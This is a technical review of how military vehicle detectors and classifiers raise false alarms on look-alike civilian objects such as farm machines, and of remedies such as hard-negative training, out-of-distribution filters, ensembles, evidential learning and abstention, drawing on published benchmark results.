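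These averages don't show what happens with the bulldozer. In a random draw, the D7 makes up only a tenth of the held-out types, so the AUROC mostly measures how well a classifier separates some military vehicles from others. Inkawhich also removed the bulldozer and tank classes from the simulated images because they might have overlapped with the trained types. A look-alike test on MSTAR would train a classifier on the nine military types and hold out the D7 every time. Because the classifier would have only military labels, the result would be the share of D7 images that score above the operating threshold, though for only one bulldozer.

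A training set can also include a vehicle type but lack a particular view of it. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from two viewing angles and tested them at the second. Thirty of the 40 types had training images at both angles, and the other ten had them only at the first. When the first angle was 15° and the second was 60°, accuracy on those ten types was 9.0%. It was 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images at 60°, so adding 60° images of the other thirty types made recognition of these ten worse.

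The networks assigned 89.5% of the images of incomplete types to one of the 30 complete types. These mistakes made up about 98% of their errors on these images, compared with 77% if the errors had been spread evenly over the wrong types. Shaya attributes this to the networks having learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign of the 30 complete types.

By the same reasoning, adding farm machines to a training set could make a detector worse. Suppose engineers train a drone's detector on overhead pictures of tanks and roadside pictures of harvesters. The detector could learn that anything viewed from above is probably a tank, and then mistake harvesters for tanks when the drone flies over them.

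Shaya describes the errors on incomplete types as "confident" and writes that a gap in the training set doesn't show up as low confidence. But the paper reports only which types the networks assigned, not their confidence scores. A network could assign nearly every image to the wrong type with scores low enough for an operating threshold to reject those errors.

### Civilian trucks labelled as military

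The most direct photographic example of a civilian vehicle mistaken for a military one is in *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis*, by Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues (2025). They added 1,860 pictures of military vehicles to the trucks in CIFAR-10, a dataset of images only 32 pixels wide. They compared an ordinary network with one whose activation function is based on quantum tunnelling, the physical effect that lets an electron pass through a barrier.

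Both networks labelled some civilian trucks as military. Maksimovic and colleagues argue that the tunnelling network's errors make more sense to a person, because the trucks it got wrong closely resemble military ones. Two of the trucks the ordinary network got wrong have white cabs, which are unusual on military vehicles. But the researchers show only a few examples and don't report how many civilian trucks they tested or how many each network got wrong, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate and have little basis for comparing the two networks. The highest accuracy they report for classifying vehicles, 99.06%, is for training images.

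They also suggest that the tunnelling network may associate red with military vehicles, because some training pictures show tanks and artillery firing with a red flame. It could then label fire engines as military. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by recolouring the fire engines. The military pictures also came from different sources than the civilian ones, so either network may have learned to recognise the source as well as the vehicle.

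Some of these errors may be unavoidable. Maksimovic and colleagues point out that many military trucks share a chassis and cab with civilian models from makers such as Iveco and Tatra. At 32 pixels, a picture may contain nothing that distinguishes the two versions. In that case, a score near 0.5 would be reasonable and a score of 0.95 would be overconfident, but the paper doesn't report the scores.

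An infrared collection recorded in 2006 allows a better-matched comparison. According to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), it contains a pickup truck and an SUV alongside seven military vehicles, including the T-72. The videos have similar backgrounds, which makes it harder for a detector to tell civilian from military vehicles by their surroundings. But successive frames are almost identical, so the collection has little variety. A pickup is also much easier to distinguish from a military vehicle than a tracked harvester is.

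The pictures in MilCivVeh, the small TNO collection, mostly show vehicles from ground level. Liezenga and colleagues caution that public images like these represent operational military data only to a limited extent. A detector's false alarm rate on the collection's civilian cars would be weak evidence of its rate on farm vehicles seen from a drone.

### When "vehicle" is the only class

Some evaluations include both military and civilian vehicles but cannot show whether detectors confuse the two. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of object detector on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames show tanks, armoured carriers and howitzers as well as ordinary cars and vans. The researchers merged them all into one "vehicle" class because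 the detectors had learned from civilian pictures and had no class for tanks.

Suppose two detectors draw a good box around each of 100 tanks and 100 cars. The first labels every vehicle correctly, while the second labels all the cars as tanks. Once the classes are merged, both have perfect precision and recall, although the second has a false alarm rate of 100% on cars. A harvester would also count as a correct detection, whether the detector labeled it a tractor or a tank.

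This study merged classes even more broadly. For detectors trained on COCO, "vehicle" also included bicycles, boats and aeroplanes, so a T-72 labelled as a boat counted as a correct detection. Even so, the best detector had an average precision of only 29.3% when a correct box needed an IoU of at least 0.5. Some errors came from gun barrels, which the hand-drawn boxes included and the detectors' boxes left out.

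The researchers acknowledge that a person would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle is a threat. They accept this limit because they wanted to see how well ready-made detectors work on military images, and did not intend them for operational use. The vehicle types in the recordings are known, so a team with access could run a stricter test by training a detector with military classes and counting how many cars and vans it reports as military vehicles. The recordings are not public, and the published description mentions no farm vehicles.

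### Failures that an average conceals

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) looked for systematic errors in a military vehicle classifier, meaning groups of similar images on which it often fails. The classifier was a ready-made vision-language model, which matches images to written class names. They tested it on 289 vehicle images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It correctly classified 81% of the images from the first video and 88% from the third, but only 45% from the second, which had poor image quality. The overall accuracy of about 78% does not show this difference. Similarly, a false alarm rate averaged over several farms could hide a bad result at one of them.

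The researchers also tried to find such groups automatically. They used the vision-language model to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. They then subtracted the average embedding for that type of vehicle, so that the remainder would mainly reflect the surroundings. A program grouped similar results, and the researchers used a second model to write a short description of each group.

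This method worked fairly well on photographs of dogs. A dog-breed classifier was right 90% of the time overall but only 71% in a group of 14 blurry pictures with cluttered backgrounds. On the Ukrainian pictures, the groups largely matched the three videos. One group contained nearly all of the second video, but its description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", didn't mention the poor image quality. Alblas and colleagues concluded that the file information would have been just as informative.

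For farm vehicles, the subtraction step could remove the cause a tester is looking for. If every harvester in the test stands in a wheat field, the average harvester embedding includes the wheat, and subtracting that average hides the background's effect. Like the crossed design described earlier, the method needs each machine photographed in several settings.

The 45% is also not a false alarm rate, because the paper describes no civilian vehicles in the Ukrainian pictures. The labels were military functions, such as armoured personnel carrier, military truck and self-propelled artillery, so a wrong answer confused one kind of military vehicle with another.

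### Right 25% of the time, confident 90% of the time

Of these cases, only the US Air Force account mentioned earlier includes a figure for confidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense*, a news digest of 13 December 2021, credits the story to Defense One. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* takes both the 90% figure and the accuracy figure from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, who said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The article doesn't cite a technical report, identify the model, give the number of images or the operating threshold, or explain how confidence was measured.

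The 90% could mean at least two things. If it was the program's average confidence score, the scores were about 65 percentage points too high. It could also be the share of cases in which the score passed some threshold. If the threshold was 0.5, the average score could have been as low as 0.45, which would be only 20 points too high.

The 25% is just as unclear. Comparing it with the confidence scores makes sense only if it is the share of the program's reports that were correct. It may also count missiles that the program failed to report, which have no score. In that case, the reports it did make could have been correct much more than 25% of the time.

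The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though Defense One describes the cause as "a subtle tweak". Simpson blamed the training data. The account doesn't mention the program mistaking any harmless object for a missile, so it gives no evidence about look-alikes.

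## What have look-alike tests on other images found?

Detectors trained on everyday photographs mistake look-alikes for a trained class roughly two to three times as often as they do unrelated objects. In a test on diseased leaves, however, most methods for flagging unfamiliar images had about as much trouble with cars as with flowers. Landmine tests show that detectors can also lose much of their accuracy when only the conditions change.

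### From collected failures to graded look-alikes

Early tests with natural images used photographs that existing networks got wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues published two such sets in 2021. ImageNet-A shows objects from trained classes that networks mislabel, while ImageNet-O shows objects from classes the networks never learned, so only ImageNet-O is comparable to a look-alike test. It contains 2,000 images, according to *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026). An image qualified if it fooled a network, whether or not a person would see a resemblance to a trained class. The comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests that stronger networks do much better on the set.

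In their 2021 study, Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark by choosing classes rather than failures. They sorted new classes into an easier and a harder group by how closely they are related to the trained ones. Dietterich and Guyer's results showed that the more similar classes are clearly harder to detect.

OpenOOD, a software framework for comparing OOD scores, also separates near-OOD from far-OOD results. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) note that version 1.5 of the OpenOOD protocol treats unfamiliar images as the positive class, whereas most plankton studies treat familiar images as positive. FPR95 figures calculated under the two conventions are therefore not comparable.

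Montoya and colleagues credit *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) with first formalising open-set detection, in which a detector must find known objects and also recognise unknown ones as unknown. The paper addressed the problem that detectors report unknown objects as known ones, often with very high confidence. It also introduced wilderness impact, the measure of lost precision described earlier.

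A recent test suggests that unknown objects in general don't typically receive very high confidence scores. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) used Deformable DETR, a detector trained on COCO's 80 classes, and measured how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match another's. The distance was 0.405 between known and unknown objects but only 0.126 between unknown objects and background, so most unknown objects scored almost as low as background. The test didn't sort unknown objects by how closely they resembled known ones, so they could still include a small group of look-alikes with high scores.

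Zhang and colleagues ran this test on COCO-Open, an earlier test set that they relabelled by hand. Its 890 images contain 4,943 known objects and 1,853 unknown ones. The earlier version had almost the same number of images but labels for only 433 unknown objects. With the new labels, the open-set error count of one detector, CAT, rose from 1,343 to 4,131. That is more than the number of unknown objects, so the count must include several boxes on some of them, and dividing it by 1,853 would not give a false alarm rate.

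Zhang and colleagues' own method had the lowest count on COCO-Open, at 308. It also had the best recall for unknown objects, at 39.2%, so every method in the comparison missed most of them.

### How FindMeIfYouCan grades unknown objects

Montoya and colleagues built FindMeIfYouCan to compare detectors on unknown objects at three degrees of similarity: near, far and farther. For the near and far sets, they used detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs labeled with 20 everyday classes. They took the unknown objects from two larger collections, COCO and Open Images, and listed the classes that resemble a trained one, such as zebras (similar to horses), leopards (cats) and beds (sofas).

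Images with a listed class went into the near set and the rest into the far set. The researchers then inspected the images by hand, removed any that showed a trained class, and added new ones. The final sets had 2,082 near images and 2,117 far ones.

However, the list includes more than look-alikes. It counts spoons, carrots and apples as near to "dining table", and clothing as near to "person". A carrot shares a setting with a dining table but not a shape. A military version of this list would group fuel drums with combine harvesters, and the group's false alarm rate might be a poor estimate of the rate for either.

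The farther set has 3,568 images, also from COCO and Open Images, but is meant for detectors trained on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes. To check the three grades, Montoya and colleagues used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. On average, the near images were the most similar to the detectors' training images, and the farther ones were the least similar.

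They tested three detector designs, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, with about a dozen OOD scores. Some scores were computed from the detector's class scores, some from its internal features and some from both. Each OOD score was used to filter the detector's boxes, with its threshold set to accept 95% of detections of familiar objects. The filter relabelled rejected boxes as "unknown".

### Are nearer objects harder?

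Nearer objects do cause more false alarms. Montoya and colleagues report the share of unknown objects that still carry a trained class after filtering, counting only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. Some filters caught almost no unknown objects, so the results with those filters are close to the detectors' own false alarm rates:

| Detector | Near: COCO, Open Images | Far: COCO, Open Images | Farther: COCO, Open Images |
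|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 44.6%, 35.0% | 20.6%, 12.7% | 4.3%, 3.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 43.6%, 34.3% | 23.2%, 15.9% | 5.3%, 5.0% |
| RT-DETR | 23.8%, 31.7% | 7.5%, 16.4% | 28.6%, 20.6% |

For all three detectors and both collections, the rate for near objects is 1.9 to 3.2 times the rate for far ones. Both rates come from the same trained detectors and the same photo collections, so resemblance is a plausible cause of the difference, as are the shared settings of objects such as carrots and tables.

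The farther column is harder to interpret. For Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, the rate drops to about 5% or less, as expected. For RT-DETR, the rate is higher for farther objects than for far ones in both collections, and in COCO it is higher even than for near ones. The detectors in the farther column have a different class list and different training images, so the columns differ in more than distance. Each detector also has its own operating threshold, and a low threshold for RT-DETR on driving scenes could produce its higher rate. Montoya and colleagues plot averages over the detectors, which fall steadily from near to farther, so the exception appears only in their detailed results.

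The results are different when measured by AUROC. Faster R-CNN with GEN, a filter that uses the class scores, has an AUROC of 0.874 for near objects in COCO and 0.845 for far ones, so the near objects seem slightly easier to tell from familiar ones. RT-DETR with ViM, a filter that combines features and class scores, also has a higher AUROC for near objects in COCO (0.968 against 0.900), but a lower one for near objects in Open Images (0.741 against 0.877).

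The likely reason is that AUROC leaves out objects without a box. A far object usually gets no box, and the few that do may be those that look most like a trained class to the detector. Suppose a detector is shown 1,000 near and 1,000 far objects and reports 446 of the near ones and 206 of the far ones as trained classes. A filter that removes half of the false alarms in each group works equally well on both, but it leaves 223 near false alarms and only 103 far ones, a difference that an operator would notice but AUROC would not show.

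Near objects are also easier to find. With some filters, a detector correctly marked about 20% of near objects as unknown, compared with around 5% of the others. Montoya and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of image classification, where near classes are harder. A classifier has to label every image, but a detector can miss an object, and a filter can only mark an object as unknown if the detector has drawn a box around it.

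### Flowers and cars among the apple leaves

Shah tested a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy". Its accuracy averaged about 93% across the five classes. Shah then gave it 8,189 photographs of flowers as look-alikes, plus 8,041 of cars and 5,640 of textures as unrelated images.

The highest softmax score separated leaves from flowers with an AUROC of 0.415. A value below 0.5 means flowers tended to score higher than leaves. The AUROC was 0.482 for cars and 0.775 for textures. FPR95 was 100%, the worst possible value, for both flowers and cars. In one example, the classifier assigned a flower to one of its leaf classes with near certainty. Shah's discussion gives an AUROC of 0.58 for what seems to be the same test on flowers. That is close to 1 − 0.415, so one of the two figures may have the direction of the score reversed, but neither is far from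 chance.

Shah had expected the flowers to be harder than the cars, which no person would mistake for leaves, but the two were about equally difficult for most of the methods tested. The classifier's scores were a poor guide to unfamiliar objects of very different kinds. If Shah had tested only flowers, the poor result would have seemed to be specific to look-alikes.

The network did contain information that could have separated flowers from leaves. When Shah compared each image's features with those of the five most similar training images, AUROC for flowers was 0.81. The Hiera-H example showed the same pattern.

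The experiment also bears on whether the forced choice of softmax causes the error. Shah rescored the same network with the energy score, which keeps the overall size of the logits that softmax discards:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

On flowers, this gave an AUROC of 0.404, slightly worse than softmax. But when Shah retrained the classifier with five separate yes-or-no outputs instead of softmax, AUROC rose to 0.794 for flowers and 0.751 for cars, without any extra images. Softmax therefore seems to have hurt performance more through its effect on training than through the final calculation. Dietterich and Guyer found a small difference between logits and softmax scores, but they compared the two within one trained network, so their test would not have detected an effect on training. Shah reports one result per method, so it is unclear how much a second training run would change the figures.

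The flowers and cars also come from different photograph collections than the apple leaves, which were photographed in orchards. The test therefore changes both the classes and the photographic conditions, so its figures can't show how many of the errors would remain if the flowers had been photographed in the same orchards.

### Plankton from a single bay

Han and colleagues avoided that problem by taking familiar and unfamiliar images from the same source. Their collection has 92 categories of plankton and suspended particles from Daya Bay. They trained networks on 54 categories, including jellyfish that can block the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. Another 26 categories of living things formed the near-OOD set, and 12 categories of bubbles, particles and body fragments formed a far-OOD set. They also tested the networks on unrelated images, such as handwritten digits and house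 numbers.

Han and colleagues criticise earlier plankton tests for using unfamiliar images taken under different conditions, because a network can then tell them from familiar images without learning what distinguishes the organisms. In their own near set, the organisms differ from the trained ones but the imaging is much the same. The set's categories are related to the trained ones in form or ecology and are rarer or less important for monitoring, so the set does not consist purely of look-alikes.

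They compared 22 OOD scores on nine network designs that classified the familiar plankton with about 95% accuracy. ViM did best overall, especially on far-OOD images. In FindMeIfYouCan, ViM applied to RT-DETR did better on near objects than on far ones in one collection and worse in the other. An OOD score's results on plankton are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on harvesters.

The published figures are also somewhat optimistic because Han and colleagues report only the best-performing network design for each OOD score. Someone choosing a design before seeing the test results would probably do worse.

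### Landmines in Italy and the United States

The landmine test mainly measures how detectors perform under changed conditions. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) trained 35 detectors on images from Italy to find replicas of two types of landmine lying on the ground, then tested them on other images from Italy and on images from the United States. The American scenes differ in terrain, slope, viewpoint and distance, and in the size and colour of the targets, but the two classes are the same.

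Every detector had a lower mean average precision on the American images, though some lost far more than others:

| Detector | Mean average precision: Italy, US | Precision: Italy, US | Recall: Italy, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 90.8%, 47.0% | 91.8%, 45.9% | 84.7%, 39.7% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 88.0%, 79.9% | 93.2%, 88.3% | 80.5%, 67.5% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 77.9%, 44.9% | 91.1%, 97.8% | 76.4%, 36.1% |

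YOLOv12-Small was the best detector in Italy but lost nearly half its mean average precision in the United States, where RF-DETR-Large came first. D-FINE-XLarge missed many more mines in the new scenes, but a larger share of its detections were correct. So new conditions don't always increase the share of detections that are false alarms.

Lekhak and colleagues show examples of detectors reporting mines where the background has similar shapes or textures, and name stones, shadows and vegetation as common sources of confusion. But they don't count these errors or separate them from other false detections, such as a mine of one type reported as the other. YOLOv12-Small's precision of 45.9% therefore doesn't measure its errors on look-alikes.

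Results on the original version of this test looked even worse because its American labels had the two mine types swapped. Correcting the swap raised the average result of five YOLOv8 detectors from 10.1% to 35.0% without changing their predictions.

### Do vision-language models make fewer of these errors?

Vision-language models have a clear advantage over an ordinary detector because they learn from far more varied images. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, which very probably include combine harvesters. But a user who wants CLIP to classify an image must still supply a list of class names. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, give the standard formula for the probability of class c:

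$$p_c = \frac{e^{\cos(f, t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(f, t_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $f$ is the list of numbers for the image, and $t_c$ is the list for a phrase such as "a photo of a tank". The constant τ, set to 0.01, greatly magnifies small differences in similarity.

Suppose CLIP has only two labels to choose from, "tank" and "car", and a photograph of a harvester has a similarity of 0.25 to "tank" and 0.22 to "car". CLIP then gives "tank" a probability of 0.95, although the photograph isn't very similar to either label. If the user adds the label "combine harvester", with a similarity of 0.30, the probability of "tank" falls below 0.01. Users can fix this error without retraining, but only for look-alikes that someone thought to list.

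Listing the right class doesn't always prevent a confident error. Dong and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs of 102 kinds of flower with every correct name on the list, and it classified 67.4% correctly. They used its highest similarity as a confidence score. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, 81.6% of the wrong ones also passed. They also found that the ordinary softmax probability often works better than more elaborate scores for spotting such errors, so this figure isn't the best CLIP can do.

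In these errors, the model mistakes one listed class for another, such as a tank for a howitzer. False alarms on unlisted objects are a separate problem, and Dong and colleagues stress that methods that work well for one often work poorly for the other. Their results show that a vision-language model can be confidently wrong about similar objects, but not how often it would report an unlisted harvester as a tank.

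The landmine test included YOLO-Worldv2, a detector trained on images paired with text. After further training on the two mine classes, its largest version scored 89.3% in Italy and 51.3% in the United States, about the same as the better ordinary YOLO detectors. These scores are evidence only about changed conditions, and training on just two classes may have reduced the benefit of the model's broader earlier training.

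Chat models that accept images can also state their confidence in words or as a percentage. This stated confidence differs from CLIP's probability, and none of these tests measures whether it is accurate for look-alikes. Montoya and colleagues suggested testing vision-language models on FindMeIfYouCan but did not do so.

### From zebras to harvesters

The higher false alarm rate for near objects in FindMeIfYouCan probably holds for vehicles too, because the shared-parts explanation applies to any kind of object. The size of the effect may be very different, though. A detector trained on Pascal VOC has 20 classes, and assigning any of them to an unknown object counts as an error. A detector whose only class is "armoured vehicle" can assign only one wrong label, which should lower the rate if everything else is equal.

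On the other hand, a harvester may be harder to distinguish from a tank than a zebra from a horse. A zebra's stripes are visible in almost any clear photograph, while the clearest difference between a harvester and a tank, the header, may be detached or hidden by the crop. Everyday photographs also tend to show animals and furniture at close range and from eye level, whereas a harvester or tank seen from a drone may be only a few dozen pixels long.

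The leaf test suggests that a network's errors may not follow human judgement. Grain trailers or barns could cause as many false alarms as harvesters, even if engineers expect harvesters to cause the most. The landmine results suggest that seasonal changes in farmland could also make errors harder to explain. If a detector misclassifies more harvesters as military vehicles in August than in April, the cause could be the ripe crop, the dust or the machines themselves.

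## What lowers false alarms on look-alikes, and at what cost?

Training the detector on look-alikes labelled as non-targets has the strongest evidence of any remedy. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, this removed 84% of a driving detector's false detections, while a filter added after training removed 46%. The experiment used everyday objects, so it doesn't give a figure for farm vehicles. Any remedy can also make a detector miss real targets, so a lower false alarm rate means little unless the tester also reports recall.

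### Naming the look-alike

Engineers can add "combine harvester" to the detector's class list. They collect photographs of harvesters, draw a labelled box around each machine and retrain the detector, which can then learn to recognize harvesters by parts such as the header. Pritt's excavator detector raised fewer false alarms once graders had their own class. The main drawbacks are the labelling work and the risk that the detector will mistake some tanks for harvesters, especially in blurred or distant views.

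An open-vocabulary detector lets a user do the same without retraining. The user types a list of phrases, and the detector scores each candidate box against every phrase, much as CLIP does with a whole image. If the list includes "combine harvester", a harvester should match that phrase better than "tank", and the software can discard the box. Some of these detectors score each phrase separately, so adding "combine harvester" may not lower the score for "tank", and the software then has to keep only the best-matching phrase for each box.

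A user can also add a background phrase to catch objects that match nothing well. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026) tested four open-vocabulary detectors on cowpea plants, whose buds and leaves are easy to confuse with their flowers. For one detector, YOLO World, they added an empty phrase to the list of phrases. Boxes that match "flower" only weakly tend to match the empty phrase better and drop out. They report substantially more false positives without the empty phrase but give no figures. The empty phrase mainly removes weak matches, so it probably wouldn't prevent a false alarm on a harvester that matches "tank" strongly.

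Prompts that tell the detector what to ignore had mixed results. YOLO World did best with a long description that ended by excluding buds, calyxes and leaves. On synthetic images, its mean average precision rose from 14.1% with "a flower" to 43.3% with this description. The description also gave the colour and species, so the exclusions don't explain the whole gain. Adding a bouquet emoji raised the figure to 49.8%, which suggests that a phrase's effect may have little to do with its literal meaning. Another detector, Grounding DINO, did best with the single word "flower".

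Changing the prompt also changes the scores. Lundqvist and colleagues note that the same object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. A user who adds "combine harvester" to the list must choose the operating threshold again, using images of real targets. Open-vocabulary detectors can also be less accurate overall. On real photographs of flowers, the best one reached a mean average precision of 55.4%, against 76.3% for an ordinary detector trained on such photographs.

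### Training on hard negatives

Engineers can instead label the look-alikes as background, which requires no new class. They first collect hard negatives, either by choosing machines that resemble the targets or by running the detector on farmland without military vehicles and saving its false alarms. They then mix these images with the original training images and continue training. The procedure minimises a total error of the form

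$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda L_{\text{look-alikes}}$$

The first term measures errors on the original images, and the second measures how strongly the detector reports targets in the look-alike images. A larger λ trains the detector more strongly to ignore look-alikes but raises the risk that it will miss tanks. The original images preserve what the detector has learned about its targets.

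Wu and colleagues used this method on YOLOv10, a fast detector, after training it on the BDD100k driving scenes. They asked a language model to suggest classes that resemble the trained ones, took about 2,000 photographs of such classes from a collection called Caltech 256, and trained for 20 more rounds. They then counted detections in 1,000 images of near objects and 1,000 images of far ones, none of which should have contained a trained class. They also tried a filter that compares the features of each detection with those of familiar objects:

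| Version of the detector | Near | Far | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 701 | 666 | 1,367 | |
| Original with filter | 363 | 371 | 734 | 46% |
| Retrained | 133 | 85 | 218 | 84% |
| Retrained with filter | 80 | 47 | 127 | 91% |

The paper's headline figure of 91% therefore combines the retraining and the filter. Retraining alone also worked on other detectors and on everyday photographs, but less consistently. Across three detector designs and two sets of trained classes, it reduced false detections of near objects by 44% to 85%.

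Part of the driving detector's drop in false detections may come from the style of the pictures. The look-alike photographs came from Caltech 256 and the test photographs from Open Images, and both collections differ from the dashboard-camera frames that the detector originally learned from. It may have learned to report less in any picture that doesn't look like a driving scene, which would help explain why retraining removed 84% of its false detections but only 67% for the detector trained on everyday photographs. A test with unfamiliar objects in real driving scenes would settle the question. Engineers who retrain a drone's detector on dealers' photographs of harvesters could run into the same problem.

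### What happened to the real targets?

Wu and colleagues kept the operating threshold at 0.25 and used the same test images before and after retraining. Mean average precision on the driving scenes fell by about one percentage point. They also report that recall hardly changed for small or heavily hidden objects, though the detector had found few of those before retraining. They plot overall recall during retraining but don't state its final value.

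A small drop in mean average precision doesn't rule out a larger drop in recall at a fixed score threshold, because mean average precision, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. If retraining halved every score, mean average precision would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.25 would remove every detection that used to score below 0.5. The average score of false detections on near objects fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and the scores of real cars and pedestrians may also have fallen somewhat.

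Wu and colleagues added a rule to Faster R-CNN that discards any box scoring higher as background than as any trained class. On driving scenes, the rule raised precision from 61.3% to 76.2% but lowered recall from 71.6% to 63.9%. Mean average precision fell by only 1.2 points, much less than recall.

At its usual setting, the filter also rejects 5% of detections of familiar objects. The counts in the table come from a stricter setting, which the researchers chose after removing familiar objects that look unusual. With those objects included, the filter would reduce false detections by 89%, leaving about 150 instead of 127. In a military test set, the unusual objects could be damaged tanks or tanks under netting, which an operator would still want to find.

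### Which look-alikes, and how many?

Closely related classes seem to make better hard negatives, but the evidence is weaker for classes that merely look alike. Wu and colleagues ranked candidate classes by their similarity to the trained ones, then retrained the driving detector with 500 images from either the closest or the most distant classes. When they ranked classes by name, retraining cut false detections on near objects from 770 to 143 with the closest classes and to 226 with the most distant. When they ranked classes by appearance, the closest and most distant left almost the same number of false detections, 233 and 239. The closest classes by name also reduced mean average precision the most, from 26.3% to 24.6%.

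A few hundred photographs may be enough to reduce false alarms on one type of look-alike. The driving detector often reported horses as pedestrians. Retraining it with 100 photographs of horses cut false pedestrians in about 900 other horse photographs from over 1,000 to roughly 300. In a separate test, 64 photographs reduced false detections by more than 60% and 200 by more than 80%, but using more than 200 helped little. The experiment gives no recall for real pedestrians, so it doesn't show whether the detector began to miss people. Farm machines may need more photographs than horses, since their shape varies by make and attached equipment.

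Synthetic images could help where photographs are scarce. Engineers render 3D models of harvesters, or generate pictures of them, and label the results as background. They need to include synthetic tanks too, because otherwise the detector can learn to treat anything that looks rendered as background and still mistake real harvesters for tanks. The final test should use real photographs. The 91% reduction isn't evidence for rendered or generated images, because the look-alike training set that Wu and colleagues call "synthesized" consists of real photographs.

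### Filtering detections after training

A filter rejects boxes whose OOD score marks them as unfamiliar, without changing the detector. The score may be the highest softmax score, the energy score, or the distance from the box's features to those of the most similar familiar objects.

A softmax or energy filter uses the same logits that produced the false alarm, so it has little to work with when a harvester has most of a tank's features. A feature-distance filter can also use evidence that the class weights suppress, such as a header. Wu and colleagues compared the filters on the false detections of near objects that remained after retraining YOLOv10:

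| Filter | Still reported, everyday photographs | Still reported, driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| Energy | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| Feature distance | 56.8% | 69.9% |

A filter that rejected 5% of all detections at random would leave 95% of the false ones, so the energy filter was only slightly better than chance. The feature-distance filter did best of the three but still left more than half of the false detections. It adds only about 0.3 milliseconds of processing.

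Combining several scores may help a little. In *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025) trained a small network to combine softmax scores, measures of uncertainty and feature-based scores for detectors on aircraft. They report an average AUROC gain of 2.7% over filters that threshold a single score. The small network needs examples of unfamiliar objects, and training it on unrelated images or synthetic features made it significantly worse. For a military detector, those examples would have to include images of farm machines, which engineers could also use to retrain the detector itself.

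### Ensembles and evidential learning

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. Engineers average the networks' scores and treat a wide spread as a sign of an unfamiliar object. If five networks give a harvester military scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the average is 0.5 and the spread is a clear warning. But if all five rely on tracks and hulls, their scores may be similar, and the warning is lost. Five networks also take about five times as much computing to train and run as one.

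Evidential learning tries to get a similar warning from one network. Instead of a single score for each class, the network outputs a positive number α for each class, which represents the amount of evidence. The probability of class k is its share of the total:

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j \alpha_j$$

With three classes, the outputs 8, 1 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.8, and so do 80, 10 and 10. The total S is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. A low total is supposed to mean that the training data contained few similar objects, even when one class has a high probability.

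Shen, Ryu and colleagues, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that the total doesn't measure this in many common versions of the method. Under ideal conditions, training pushes the outputs towards

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\,\eta_k$$

where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class k for that image and ν is a constant that the engineer sets in advance. The true probabilities add up to 1, so with three classes and ν at 100, the total for a familiar object approaches 103 however many photographs the network has learned from. More data should reduce uncertainty about familiar objects, but here it doesn't. When the researchers trained networks on growing parts of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose while the reported uncertainty stayed almost constant.

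The formula doesn't help with a harvester, because it describes only images like those in training. The network may not give a harvester a low total unless the engineers also train it to do so for unfamiliar objects. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential learning works much like an energy score, which also depends on the overall size of a network's outputs. Evidential learning can therefore still flag unfamiliar images, but a look-alike with most of a tank's features may well get a high total.

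They suggest combining the two approaches. They train several networks on different random parts of the data, then train a single network to reproduce both the average of those networks' predictions and how much they disagree. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this and similar methods flagged unfamiliar images better than ordinary evidential learning. The final network takes no more computation to run than any other, but training takes more. The experiments used image classifiers, and the unfamiliar images included house numbers, clothing and corrupted photographs, so they are weak evidence about detectors and look-alikes.

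### Abstention

With abstention, the software withholds a class when its score is too low and passes the case to a person or another sensor. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (Padmanaban and Feng, 2026) describes a roadside system that uses abstention when sorting passing vehicles into six body types. A detector finds each vehicle, and a second network classifies it. If the highest softmax score is below 0.60, the system returns "unknown".

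The researchers tested the system on a street in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which had also supplied some of the training pictures, and then at new sites. For minivans, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 2.4% to 25.0%:

| Minivans | Ann Arbor | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 of 126 (91%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Wrong class | 8 of 126 (6%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| "Unknown" | 3 of 126 (2%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

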